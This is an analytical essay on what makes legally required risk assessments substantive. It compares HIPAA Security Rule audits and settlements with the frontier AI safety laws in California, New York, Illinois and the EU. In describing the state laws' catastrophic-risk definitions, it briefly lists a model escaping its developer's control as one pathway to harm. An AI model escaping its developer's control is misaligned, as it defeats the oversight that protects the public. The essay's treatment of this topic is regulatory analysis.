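# What makes a required AI risk assessment more than paperwork: lessons from HIPAA enforcement

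## The legal duties and the difference between a document and an assessment

A legal duty to assess risk requires an organisation to work out how its activities could lead to harm and to keep a written record of what it finds. US hospitals and health insurers have had to do this for their electronic patient records since 2005. Developers of the most advanced AI models have had to do it in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and their assessments must cover harm on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. In both fields, the organisation that creates the risk also writes the assessment, and the regulator often has little other evidence.

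Two hospitals can get such a document in very different ways. One buys a security policy manual from a vendor, puts its own name on the cover and files it. The other looks for its patient records, finds copies on laptops that nurses take on home visits, notes that anyone who stole a laptop could read them, and encrypts the laptops. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Report on 2016-2017 HIPAA Audits* describes auditors receiving template manuals like the first hospital's, with no sign that anyone had adapted them to the organisation or put them into practice.

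### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis for most federal medical privacy rules in the United States. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Security Rule under HIPAA in February 2003. The rule protects electronic protected health information (ePHI), which is patient data in electronic form, whether stored on a server, a phone or a memory stick.

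The rule binds two kinds of organisation, together called regulated entities. Covered entities are health care providers, insurers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. Business associates are contractors that handle patient data for covered entities, such as billing companies or cloud hosts. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), a branch of HHS, enforces the rule. It investigates complaints and reported breaches, occasionally runs audits, and can settle cases or impose penalties.

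The main legal duties are in two short clauses of the *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A), "Risk analysis", requires a regulated entity to carry out an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the possible risks to the ePHI it holds, and of any vulnerabilities. The assessment must cover the data's confidentiality (nobody sees it without authority), integrity (nobody alters or destroys it without authority) and availability (authorized people can get it when they need it). Clause (B), "Risk management", requires the entity to put in place "security measures sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level".

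An organisation can meet either duty and fail the other, and OCR's auditors found examples of both. It can describe its risks accurately and then do nothing about them, or buy a security product without any analysis showing that the product addresses a risk it faces.

Neither clause names a specific safeguard. A separate provision on flexibility lets a regulated entity choose any measures that reasonably and appropriately meet the rule's standards, as long as it considers its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost of the measures, and the probability and severity of the risks. The rule's specifications are either "required" or "addressable", and encryption is addressable. The entity must therefore assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its own environment, and encrypt if it is. If it is not, the entity must document why and adopt an equivalent measure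 where one would be reasonable.

So the rule sends the question of encrypting laptops back to the risk analysis, and HHS, in its guidance on risk analysis, lists "whether and how to use encryption" among the decisions that the analysis should inform. The guidance prescribes no method. It does set out elements that any method has to include, and the laptop case shows how they fit together:

1. The hospital finds out where its ePHI is, and the search turns up the laptops.
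2. It pairs threats with vulnerabilities. Here the threat is theft and the vulnerability is a disk that anyone can read.
3. It checks what protection already exists and whether staff use it properly. Suppose there is a login password, which does nothing for a disk that a thief has removed.
4. It estimates how likely a theft is and how bad the result would be, and from those two estimates it assigns a level of risk.
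5. It lists corrective actions, and the list goes straight into risk management.

If the search had shown that the laptops stored no data and only gave access to a central server, disk encryption would have been a poor use of money, and the hospital would have bought login controls instead. The same method leads to different purchases depending on what the hospital finds.

### What the AI laws require

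Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that share a "core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the laws specify, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

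Governor Gavin Newsom signed **California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (California Legislature) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds (levels of model ability that could pose a catastrophic risk), how it applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk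 from internal use.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments that brought it close to California's law on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and enforce them. The list of topics for the framework is nearly word for word the same as California's, but California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it.

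**Illinois, SB 315.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed this act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin on 1 January 2028. The duty to publish a model report has no later start date. During 2027, developers must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, although California will already have required them to write one.

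**Article 55 of the EU AI Act** has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting those duties. A company that signs the code writes a framework, sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, and sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model reaches the market. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine these providers began in August 2026.

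The state laws have a clear counterpart to HIPAA's risk analysis but only a partial counterpart to its risk management. Clause (B) of the Security Rule holds a hospital to an outside standard, a "reasonable and appropriate level" of risk, although that standard is loosely defined. The three states instead require a developer to describe how it will reduce risk and then follow that description. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, surveyed California's laws in November 2026 and found none that sets a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Article 55 is closer to HIPAA on this point because it makes mitigation itself a duty.

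This arrangement gives developers an incentive to be vague, because the more they commit to, the more they can be held to. A developer that promises to delay a release if the score on a named test exceeds a stated threshold can break that promise, and in New York a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. A developer that promises to "take results into account" can hardly break that promise. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this only slightly weakens the incentive, because the prohibition exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and vague statements are hard to prove false.

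### Why legislators leave the plan to the firm

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave this kind of law its usual name, management-based regulation, in a 2003 article in *Law & Society Review*. Such a law requires a firm to study its hazards, plan how to control them and carry out the plan, but leaves the plan's content to the firm. The article's cases included chemical plant safety and food safety, where processors must find the points at which contamination could enter and decide how to control each one.

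Management-based regulation is for cases in which firms differ a great deal and the regulator cannot readily measure the outcome it cares about. Where firms are similar enough for one order to suit them all, a government can use what Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, such as ordering every hospital to encrypt every laptop to protect patient data. Where somebody can measure the result, the government can use performance-based regulation, such as penalising hospitals for each record they lose.

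Health data fits that description fairly well. The Security Rule covers both a dentist with two computers and an insurer with tens of millions of members, and no single list of controls would suit them both. Outcomes are also hard to observe. A hospital may not notice for months that somebody has copied its records, and one with no known breach may just have been lucky.

With frontier AI the reasons are a little different. Variety among firms matters less, because the few developers resemble each other more than dentists resemble insurers. Measurement is a bigger obstacle, because nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to find out whether a developer's precautions work. Another reason is the gap in knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early may entrench rules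 that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The companies have much of the relevant expertise, so under SB 53 they design the precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get some power to check.

A second argument is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start on these grounds. Even a regulator that knew everything the developers know today could write a rule that was useless in eighteen months. A duty to keep assessing would go out of date more slowly than a list of approved safeguards.

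Both arguments seem sound within their limits, but a regulator that knows too little to write the firm's plan will also find it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, so an auditor who could never have designed a hospital's security can still ask why the analysis omits the laptops. But the problem gets worse as the judgment gets more technical, and judging whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen is more technical than working out where a hospital's laptops are.

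Ignorance is only part of the problem, because firms and the public also want different things from the assessment. When a hospital loses a laptop, it shares the harm with its patients. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product when its competitors do not. A legislature that relies on the firm's superior knowledge is relying on the firm to look for bad news about itself and write it down.

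### Paperwork compliance and substantive assessment

Paperwork compliance, then, means producing documents that meet the form of a duty without affecting any decision about risk. A substantive assessment is one that is specific enough to be wrong, and tied to decisions that would differ if its findings differed. A single question separates the two in most cases: **would a different finding have led to a different action?**

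The hospital with the template manual had no finding that could affect what it did, so replacing the manual with a competitor's would change nothing there. The hospital that encrypted its laptops acted on what it found, and would have spent the money elsewhere if the laptops had held no patient data.

An honest assessment can conclude that no further action is needed. Suppose a hospital searches its laptops carefully for patient data, finds none, and buys nothing. The assessment changed nothing, but it still passes because the hospital would have acted if it had found patient data. Someone who judges assessments by the number of new safeguards that follow would get this case wrong.

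Suppose a hospital encrypts every laptop because its supplier offered a discount, and a consultant afterwards writes a risk analysis to match. The hospital's patients are safer than those of many hospitals with better paperwork. The assessment still fails, because the test applies to the assessment itself, and good security can come from luck, habit or a good sales pitch. The failure matters later, when the hospital starts keeping backups on portable drives. This time no discount prompts it to encrypt them, and no one at the hospital is looking for the risk.

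Much the same question applies to AI. Suppose a developer has committed to stronger safeguards if its model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Before testing, it specifies the tests and the score that would count as serious help. It also has the safeguards ready and can delay the release. Another developer fixes its launch date and safeguards first, then runs similar tests to have something for the model report. The two published reports could look much alike, with the same charts. All three state laws touch on this difference by requiring every framework to cover the review of assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". But a developer can describe such a review in its framework and still hold it after deciding whether to deploy.

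The definition requires specificity as well as a link to decisions because the link alone gives people a reason to misjudge the risk. If a rating of "high" means a three-month delay, people with a launch to protect have a reason to choose "medium", and if nobody has defined "medium", nobody can show that they were wrong. Vague claims have the same problem. It is hard to say what would count as evidence against "the model's risks are acceptable given our safeguards". A more specific claim is that "novices who used the model completed the laboratory task no more often than novices who used a search engine". An outsider could repeat that experiment and get a different result.

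An organisation must also act on the specific risks it identifies. It can list its unencrypted laptops by serial number and still leave them unencrypted, and OCR audited some organisations that had identified risks but failed to respond to them. A lawyer quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) on OCR's audits said that the agency expects a risk management plan to correspond "one to one" with the risk analysis. It also looks for evidence that the organisation is carrying out the plan, for example that it had encrypted all its desktops by the date it gave.

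Records like these are about the best an outsider can hope for. Nobody can observe what a hospital or developer would have done if the finding had been different, so a reader has to infer it from evidence such as a commitment made before the test, an item in the plan that addresses an item in the analysis, or a bad result that delayed something. This inference can be wrong, because a careful organisation may keep poor records and a careless one may hire someone who writes good ones.

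A hospital's HIPAA risk analysis stays in its files unless OCR asks for it, whereas the safety frameworks and model reports under the AI laws are public, partly to inform people outside the company. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. A model report that changed no decision at the developer might therefore still change one in a legislature, which would make it more than paperwork. But reading that a model's risks are "acceptable given our safeguards" gives legislators, like other readers, nothing to act on unless the report includes a finding that could have come out differently.

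## What HIPAA audits and investigations found

OCR mostly reviews risk analyses when it investigates a breach. Its audits are much rarer, but they better show how ordinary clinics and billing companies meet the requirement, because OCR does not select organizations for audit on the basis of a breach.

### The desk audits of 2016 and 2017

The HITECH Act of 2009, a health information technology law, required HHS to audit regulated entities periodically. In a 2012 pilot, OCR's auditors visited covered entities to examine how they applied the HIPAA rules, and found problems with both risk analysis and risk management. In the second round, OCR tried a cheaper method, the desk audit, in which auditors read what an organisation submits without visiting it or testing its systems.

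According to HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), OCR sorted covered entities by type, size, location and ownership, drew names at random from each category, and ended up with 166. Of these, 150 were providers. More than half of the providers were practitioners, and only 25 were hospitals. OCR then asked these entities for lists of their business associates and drew 41 at random from the combined lists.

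Of the 166 covered entities audited, 103 were randomly assigned questions about privacy and breach notices, and the other 63 were assigned questions about risk analysis and risk management. All 41 business associates had to answer questions about risk. The risk results therefore cover 104 organisations, about half of the 207 audited.

Each organisation had ten business days to upload its documents. For risk analysis, OCR wanted:

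- the current analysis and earlier ones, with their results
- the policies and procedures for doing the analysis
- evidence that the organisation followed that process, that the people responsible could get at the documents, and that somebody reviewed and updated them

The request for risk management was similar, but it also covered evidence of what the organisation had done to manage its risks. Asking for earlier analyses was sensible because a consultant can write one analysis in ten days, but a series that changes as the organisation changes is much harder to produce on demand.

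Auditors rated each organisation's compliance with each duty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the organisation complied, and a 2 meant that it substantially met the criteria and could show that it had put its policies into practice. A 3 meant that it had tried to comply, but its efforts were inadequate or it had misunderstood the rule. A 4 meant negligible effort, and HHS gives the example of policies copied directly from an association's template. A 5 meant that there was no evidence of a serious attempt to comply.

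| Rating | Risk analysis: covered entities | Risk analysis: business associates | Risk management: covered entities | Risk management: business associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compliant) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 | 28 | 21 |
| 5 (no serious attempt) | 13 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 63 | 41 | 63 | 41 |
| Share rated 1 or 2 | 14% | 17% | 6% | 12% |

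Of the 104 organisations, 52 received a poor rating of 4 or 5 for risk analysis, and 72 did for risk management. The risk management results were worse partly because, as HHS points out, an organisation that has not properly identified its risks cannot link its security plan to them.

The same round of audits shows that these organisations could comply with some requirements. Of the covered entities audited on privacy and breach notices, 71% had told patients about breaches within the legal deadline, and most had posted their privacy notice prominently on their website, but only 2% fully met the requirements for its content. Most organisations met the duties that an outsider can check in a minute, such as a date or a web link, while judging whether a risk analysis is accurate and thorough takes far longer.

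One reason to discount the low ratings somewhat is that a desk audit assesses documents, so a clinic with good security and bad files would do badly. Of the 56 organisations that responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, half agreed with the findings or adopted the recommendations, but 20 said they had misread the law or the request and had sent too little or nothing.

Even if all 20 organisations that said they misunderstood the request had an adequate risk analysis, the number of adequate analyses would rise only from 16 to 36 out of 104, and about two-thirds of the organisations would still have failed. For risk management, where 20 organisations also said they misunderstood, the same assumption leaves 72% failing. Some organisations that never responded may also have misread the request, so misunderstanding could explain more of the failures than this, but it would have to have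 been very common to reverse the result. HHS's inspector general later made a separate criticism, that the audits covered too few of the rule's requirements.

### What the organisations sent in

When OCR asked for risk analyses, some organisations sent unrelated documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a document about pharmacy fraud, waste and abuse, and a conflict-of-interest page for employees to sign. It looks as if somebody with ten days to answer searched the files for anything that seemed related to compliance. HHS doesn't say how many organisations did this, so it may have been only a few. The unadapted template manuals and the vendor records seem to have been more common.

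Providers commonly sent records of a security contractor's work without an analysis explaining why the contractor was doing it. Even a good contractor could have been monitoring the billing server while nurses carried patient records on laptops, and the provider would have had no document that revealed the gap.

HHS found that some organisations wrongly assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied the whole Security Rule. Others had hired outside firms to do the risk analysis, and those firms frequently failed to meet the requirements. Hiring help is permitted and often wise, but the regulated entity remains legally responsible, and an organisation that doesn't understand the requirements will have trouble noticing when its consultant misunderstands them too.

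Organisations that could show some risk management, but not enough, commonly sent OCR a security risk analysis they had done for a different government programme. Medicare and Medicaid ran incentive schemes to get hospitals and doctors to use certified electronic health record systems, and the analysis was one of the measures in those schemes. These organisations had done real work, but their analysis covered only the patient data in the certified system, so it left out whatever staff had copied into email, spreadsheets or a portable drive.

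Other organisations did the analysis but did not follow through. Some had included encryption in their remediation plans but had not implemented it, or had taken unreasonably long to do so. One had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but had not updated it since.

One small provider's risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much improved in 2013, and comprehensive and detailed by 2015. This shows that a small organisation can produce a good risk analysis, even though a lack of staff and money is the usual excuse for a poor one. HHS does not report what prompted the change, and a single case cannot show how often providers improve. OCR could see the improvement only because it had asked for the old versions.

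### Enforcement up to 2024

Organisations that pay after an OCR investigation usually do so under a resolution agreement, a settlement in which they also accept a corrective action plan that OCR monitors. *Resolution Agreements*, HHS's list of settlements and penalties, begins in July 2008. For several years there were few cases, and the payments were small by later standards.

Payments grew in the 2010s. The insurer WellPoint paid $1.7 million in 2013, and the hospital group Advocate Health Care paid $5.55 million in 2016. In October 2018 WellPoint, by then renamed Anthem, paid $16 million after what HHS called the largest health data breach in history. OCR also imposed a $4.3 million penalty on the MD Anderson cancer centre in this period, but a federal appeals court later threw it out.

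Risk analysis was a theme of these cases well before OCR began a campaign on it. In December 2015, HHS stressed the need for an "organization wide risk analysis" in the title of an announcement. In February 2018, OCR announced a settlement with an organisation that had suffered five breaches and, according to the announcement's title, "failed to heed HIPAA's risk analysis and risk management rules". From 2019, OCR put much of its effort into enforcing a different duty, giving patients copies of their records, and by September 2021 it had resolved 20 such cases, many of them small.

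Ransomware then changed the caseload. This malicious software encrypts an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment for the key, and they often steal the data as well. The first settlement on the list with ransomware in its title dates from October 2023. In July 2024 Heritage Valley Health System paid $950,000 after an attack. Bloomberg Tax's *Health System to Pay $950,000 to Resolve HHS Privacy Violations* (2024) reports that OCR found the system had not done a compliant risk analysis, had no contingency plan for emergencies, and had inadequate policies on who could access patient data.

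### The Risk Analysis Initiative

Later in 2024, OCR began its Risk Analysis Initiative, an enforcement campaign focused on the single clause that requires a risk analysis. The eighth case, in April 2025, involved what HHS (2025) called a small New York neurology practice. A month later, HHS (2025) announced the ninth, against Comstar, a Massachusetts company that does billing for ambulance services. The tenth, against the accounting firm BST, is the subject of *OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Health Care Compliance*. The duty to analyze risk applies to whoever holds the patient data, including an accounting firm.

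McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026) counts 16 agreements between January and August 2025 that featured a failed risk analysis, followed by a six-month gap in announcements after BST. The next two came in February and March 2026, with a treatment centre for substance use disorders and with MMG Fusion, a company that makes software for dental practices. Both agreements are dated June 2025, so at least part of the gap came from a delay in announcing them. But the health lawyer Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, wrote in August that OCR's settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

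On 23 April 2026 OCR announced four ransomware settlements. According to HHS, the attacks affected more than 427,000 people. The four organisations paid a total of $1,165,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. OCR found that none of them had done an accurate and thorough risk analysis. One of them, Consociate, which runs benefit plans for employers, reported in late 2021 that attackers had encrypted some of its systems. It later learned that they had got in through a phishing email in July 2020.

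OCR's count of Initiative cases understates enforcement of the risk analysis duty. These four settlements all cited the clause that the Initiative is about, but they raised the count by only one, from 12 to 13.

HHS (2026) announced the Initiative's 14th case in June, a ransomware settlement with the employee health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts. In July, HHS announced another ransomware settlement, with OSF Healthcare, a hospital system based in Illinois. The latest large case involved Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, which settled on 29 October. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) sets out the findings, and *LVHN reaches $65 million settlement over patient data breach* (LehighValleyNews.com) gives the number of patients. The first row of the table below covers the treatment centre, whose case HHS (2026) described in February.

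| Organisation (2026 settlement) | Trigger | People affected | OCR's findings | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the World Ranch (February) | Phishing of a staff email account | 1,980 | Risk analysis | $103,000 |
| Axia Women's Health (April) | Ransomware | 37,989 | Risk analysis | $320,000 |
| Assured Imaging (April) | Ransomware | 244,813 | Risk analysis; improper disclosure; late notice to patients | $375,000 |
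| Consociate (April) | Phishing, then ransomware | 136,539 | Risk analysis | $225,000 |
| Star Group health plan (April) | Ransomware | 9,316 | Risk analysis; improper disclosure | $245,000 |
| Spencer Gifts health plan (June) | Ransomware | 10,023 | Risk analysis; policies and procedures | $450,000 |
| OSF Healthcare (July) | Ransomware | 53,907 | Risk analysis; improper disclosure; late notice to patients and HHS | $552,250 |
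| Lehigh Valley Health Network (October) | Ransomware | 134,000 | Risk analysis; no regular review of system activity; improper disclosure; late notice to patients and OCR | $800,000 |

The payments were not proportional to the number of people affected. Spencer's plan paid twice as much as Consociate over a breach that affected less than a tenth as many people. The cases are also old. Top of the World Ranch reported its breach about three years before OCR announced the settlement, and Assured Imaging about six years before. OCR's 2026 findings therefore mostly show how organisations assessed risk around 2020 to 2023.

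### Has OCR moved on to risk management?

If a regulator enforces only the duty to analyse risk, organisations might produce better analyses without protecting their laptops any better. OCR seems to have recognised this problem. Its priorities for 2026 include building on the Initiative "with an expansion to risk management", according to a statement published in DataBreaches.Net's *HHS OCR comments on its 2026 priorities*. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Releases Video on HIPAA Security Rule Risk Management Requirements* reports that Paula Stannard, OCR's director, confirmed the plan.

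The video in that title came out on 8 April 2026, and it gives the clearest account of what OCR would look for. Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule* (2026) summarises it. Policies alone do not satisfy investigators, who want records showing that somebody put the measures in place, such as:

- remediation plans with time frames
- meeting notes that show progress
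- approvals by management
- screenshots of system settings
- audit logs

OCR also described investigations of unnamed organisations that had identified weaknesses and left them unfixed for years, or had seen attackers exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Another organisation required passwords of only four characters.

So far the extension has produced guidance but no visible cases. The findings OCR announced for the eight settlements in the table do not include a failure of risk management. Neither do those for MMG Fusion, where OCR cited the risk analysis, an improper disclosure and a failure to notify clients. Mintz mentions recent settlements in which OCR noted a failure to address identified risks, and the February 2018 case shows that OCR has long been willing to use the clause. But there is no sign that OCR has used it more often since the announcement.

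The delay in OCR's cases partly explains this. If investigations take three to six years, any that OCR opened after announcing the extension would not settle until 2029 or later. However, the duty to manage risk is as old as the duty to analyse it, so OCR could have cited it in cases that were already open, but either chose not to or did not have the evidence.

Evidence may well be the larger obstacle. OCR can prove that a hospital failed to analyse its risks by requesting the analysis and reading it. To prove that the hospital failed to manage its risks, OCR has to show which risks the hospital faced, which measures would have been reasonable for a hospital of that size, and that the measures in place fell short. The simplest way is to compare the hospital's actions with its own list of risks, but a hospital without a proper analysis has no such list, which makes poor risk management harder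 to prove.

This can discourage candid risk analyses. An organisation that writes down a serious risk and then ignores it has supplied the evidence for a finding of wilful neglect, which carries heavier penalties. Mintz reports OCR saying that failures of this kind frequently support such a finding. An organisation that never looked for risks gets the standard finding about its risk analysis. That doesn't make it safer not to look, since not looking is also a violation and leaves the organisation open to attack, but a lawyer worried about discovery might still prefer a vague analysis to a candid one.

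Risk management does appear in the settlements as a remedy. OSF and Top of the World Ranch both had to promise a risk management plan based on a new risk analysis. According to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's study of the four April agreements, the corrective action plans require organisations to submit the scope and method of the new analysis to OCR and revise the work until OCR approves it. Consociate's analysis must include a complete inventory, scans for weaknesses, and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. In effect, OCR requires organisations to connect analysis to action after a breach, though it has rarely punished anyone for lacking that connection.

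### The hindsight objection

All nine of these settlements followed a breach or another security incident. An obvious objection is that every breached hospital would then have broken the rule, even one whose analysis was as good as anybody could have written the day before the attack. An attacker always gets in through some weakness, and either the organisation's analysis listed it, in which case the organisation failed to manage a known risk, or the analysis missed it and so was not "accurate and thorough".

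The settlements cannot resolve the complaint. Sidley notes that the April agreements contain no admission of liability, and because the cases settled, no judge has tested OCR's finding. OCR also uses the same phrase, a failure to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis, for an organisation with no analysis and for one with a decent analysis that missed a server. Fisher calls it "the go to finding of a settlement", and readers can learn little from it about any one case.

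OCR chose organisations at random for its 2016-2017 audits and checked whether any were already under investigation. About 85% of the 104 organisations had an inadequate risk analysis, which suggests that a breach is not what makes an analysis look bad.

The business associate audits are a better test of whether hindsight about a breach explains the poor ratings, because HHS reports that 32 of the 41 business associates told OCR they had never had one. Only seven of the 41 received a 1 or 2 for risk analysis, so at least 25 of the 32 with no known breach (78%) had an inadequate analysis. For risk management, the figure is at least 27 of the 32. Some of these companies may have had a breach without noticing it, but a breach nobody knew about could not have influenced the auditors.

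So the objection fails as a general explanation of OCR's findings. Most organisations had poor risk analyses whether or not anyone had attacked them.

The same numbers also make the settlements poor evidence that good risk analysis prevents breaches. Announcing the OSF settlement, Stannard said that organisations which do not know their threats and vulnerabilities "will often learn the hard way". That may be true, but if around 85% of organisations have an inadequate analysis, then most breached organisations will have one too, even if a good analysis does nothing to prevent a breach. Showing that analysis protects patients would require comparing breach rates between organisations that do it well and organisations that do it badly. The audits were far too small for that, with only 16 good ones among the 104 organisations.

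The audits do not fully answer the objection. OCR set the standard for both the audits and the investigations, so neither provides an independent opinion on whether OCR asks too much. This criticism has some force for the 36 organisations that received a 3 for risk analysis, since they had at least tried. It has very little for the 52 that received a 4 or 5, because no reasonable standard accepts a copied template or a document about pharmacy fraud. The audits are also a decade old and leaned towards small providers, and HHS did not break the ratings down by size. They are therefore weaker evidence about a system like OSF or Lehigh Valley, which can afford a security department.

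A high failure rate across the sector also cannot prove that a particular hospital deserved its settlement. The useful evidence for that is what the hospital had on file before the attack. If the files contain no risk analysis, or one that omits the server the attackers used, an investigator can identify the fault without relying on the breach. The case is harder if the analysis included the server but rated its risk as low, because a sensible person may have made that judgement and been unlucky.

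Risk management cases would be the least vulnerable to the objection. When an organisation identified a weakness and recommended a fix in its own analysis two years earlier, but never made the fix, OCR does not need to argue about what a careful analyst would have foreseen. The unnamed investigations in OCR's video seem to be of this kind. Unfortunately, OCR has been slowest to make these cases public.

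For the AI laws, the audits are more useful than the investigations. A regulator that reads a developer's risk assessment only after a catastrophe has acted too late, and the developer then has its strongest case for arguing that the assessment looks inadequate only in hindsight. The regulator can avoid both problems by reading assessments from developers that have had no incident. In health care, OCR learned from such reviews that the typical risk analysis was inadequate even where nothing had yet gone wrong.

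## Deciding what the assessment must cover and when to redo it

Many risk assessments go wrong at the first step, choosing what to include. If a system is left out, nobody rates the risk to it, and a reader usually cannot tell from the finished document that it is missing. Kathleen Kenney, a lawyer formerly at OCR, says in *HIPAA Risk Analysis Should Be Thorough and Helpful* that the big challenge for covered entities is working out exactly where all their patient data is.

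### Where a health organisation has to look

According to HHS's guidance, a risk analysis must cover all the ePHI that an organisation creates, receives, maintains or transmits, regardless of its source, its location or the種type of device that holds it. This applies to everything from a single workstation to a network that connects several sites. To find the data, HHS suggests reviewing past and current projects, interviewing people and reading documentation. The organisation must also write down what it finds. Interviews can uncover data that the IT department may not know about, such as an appointment list that a clinic keeps in somebody's personal email account.

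When HHS announced the OSF settlement in July 2026, it advised organisations to identify how ePHI enters, flows through and leaves their systems. Tracing that flow finds systems that an equipment inventory would miss, such as a file-sharing service that the hospital doesn't own but may use to send a patient's scan to an outside specialist.

A hospital's risk analysis includes its contractors, even though they must also do their own. In its guidance, HHS asks whether vendors or consultants create, receive, maintain or transmit the organisation's ePHI. *HIPAA Risk Analyses for Digital Health*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, recommends sorting vendors by the amount and sensitivity of the patient data they handle, then reading each vendor's own risk analysis. Before an acquisition, the firm advises the buyer to check whether the target's analysis covered all its systems and to look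 for pilot AI tools that the analysis left out. After the purchase, the buyer should add the acquired systems to its own analysis.

The current rule does not require any particular form of inventory, although HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes to make a written one compulsory. The rule also does not let a hospital leave out a system because it seems unimportant. The hospital can instead include the system and rate its risk as low, which takes one line and records the judgement so that somebody can challenge it later.

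### Three cases of missing systems

Affinity Health Plan, an insurer, returned several photocopiers to a leasing company without erasing their hard drives, which had stored data from documents staff copied. HHS found that Affinity had disclosed the information of up to 344,579 people this way, and that its risk analysis had not covered the drives. Affinity paid $1,215,780.

In a second case, an individual's server was connected to a network that held patient data from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Largest HIPAA Settlement to Date* (2014). HHS's *NY and Presbyterian Hospital Settlement Agreement* describes how an error in reconfiguring the server made the data of 6,800 patients available to Google and other search engines. The hospital's risk analysis had not covered all its equipment, applications and data systems. The analysis by its partner, Columbia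 University, had left out the server that gave access to the hospital's data, according to HHS's *Columbia University Resolution Agreement*. *Internet exposure breach results in $4.8 million HIPAA settlements* (2014) reports that the hospital paid $3.3 million and the university $1.5 million.

The third organisation, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), did six risk analyses between 2003 and 2013, but JD Supra's *OCR's Recent $2.7 Million Settlement* reports that, in OCR's view, they failed to address all the ePHI the university held. From January 2011 to July 2013, staff had been storing the data of 3,044 people with an internet service that had no agreement to protect it. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with OHSU does not list a faulty risk analysis among the violations, so it is only an inference that the analyses missed the internet service. The remedy supports that inference, because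 OHSU had to do a new analysis covering all its facilities and every system, network and device that handles ePHI.

These cases cannot show that forgotten systems are more dangerous than known ones, because OCR investigated after something had leaked, and we don't hear about forgotten systems that leak nothing. But in the first two cases, the organisations had also failed to protect the equipment they had left out of their assessments, as one would expect, since people rarely protect equipment they have forgotten about. Affinity had no procedure for returning hard drives, and neither the hospital nor Columbia had checked that the server was secure.

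An investigator could also check for these faults without hindsight, for example by seeing whether a risk analysis included copiers. In 2010 an insurer might reasonably not have known that copiers have hard drives, but that excuse would not apply to a server on a hospital network.

### An inventory for a frontier developer

A frontier developer's list should start with its models. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer therefore needs to know where every copy is, much as a hospital needs to know where its records are.

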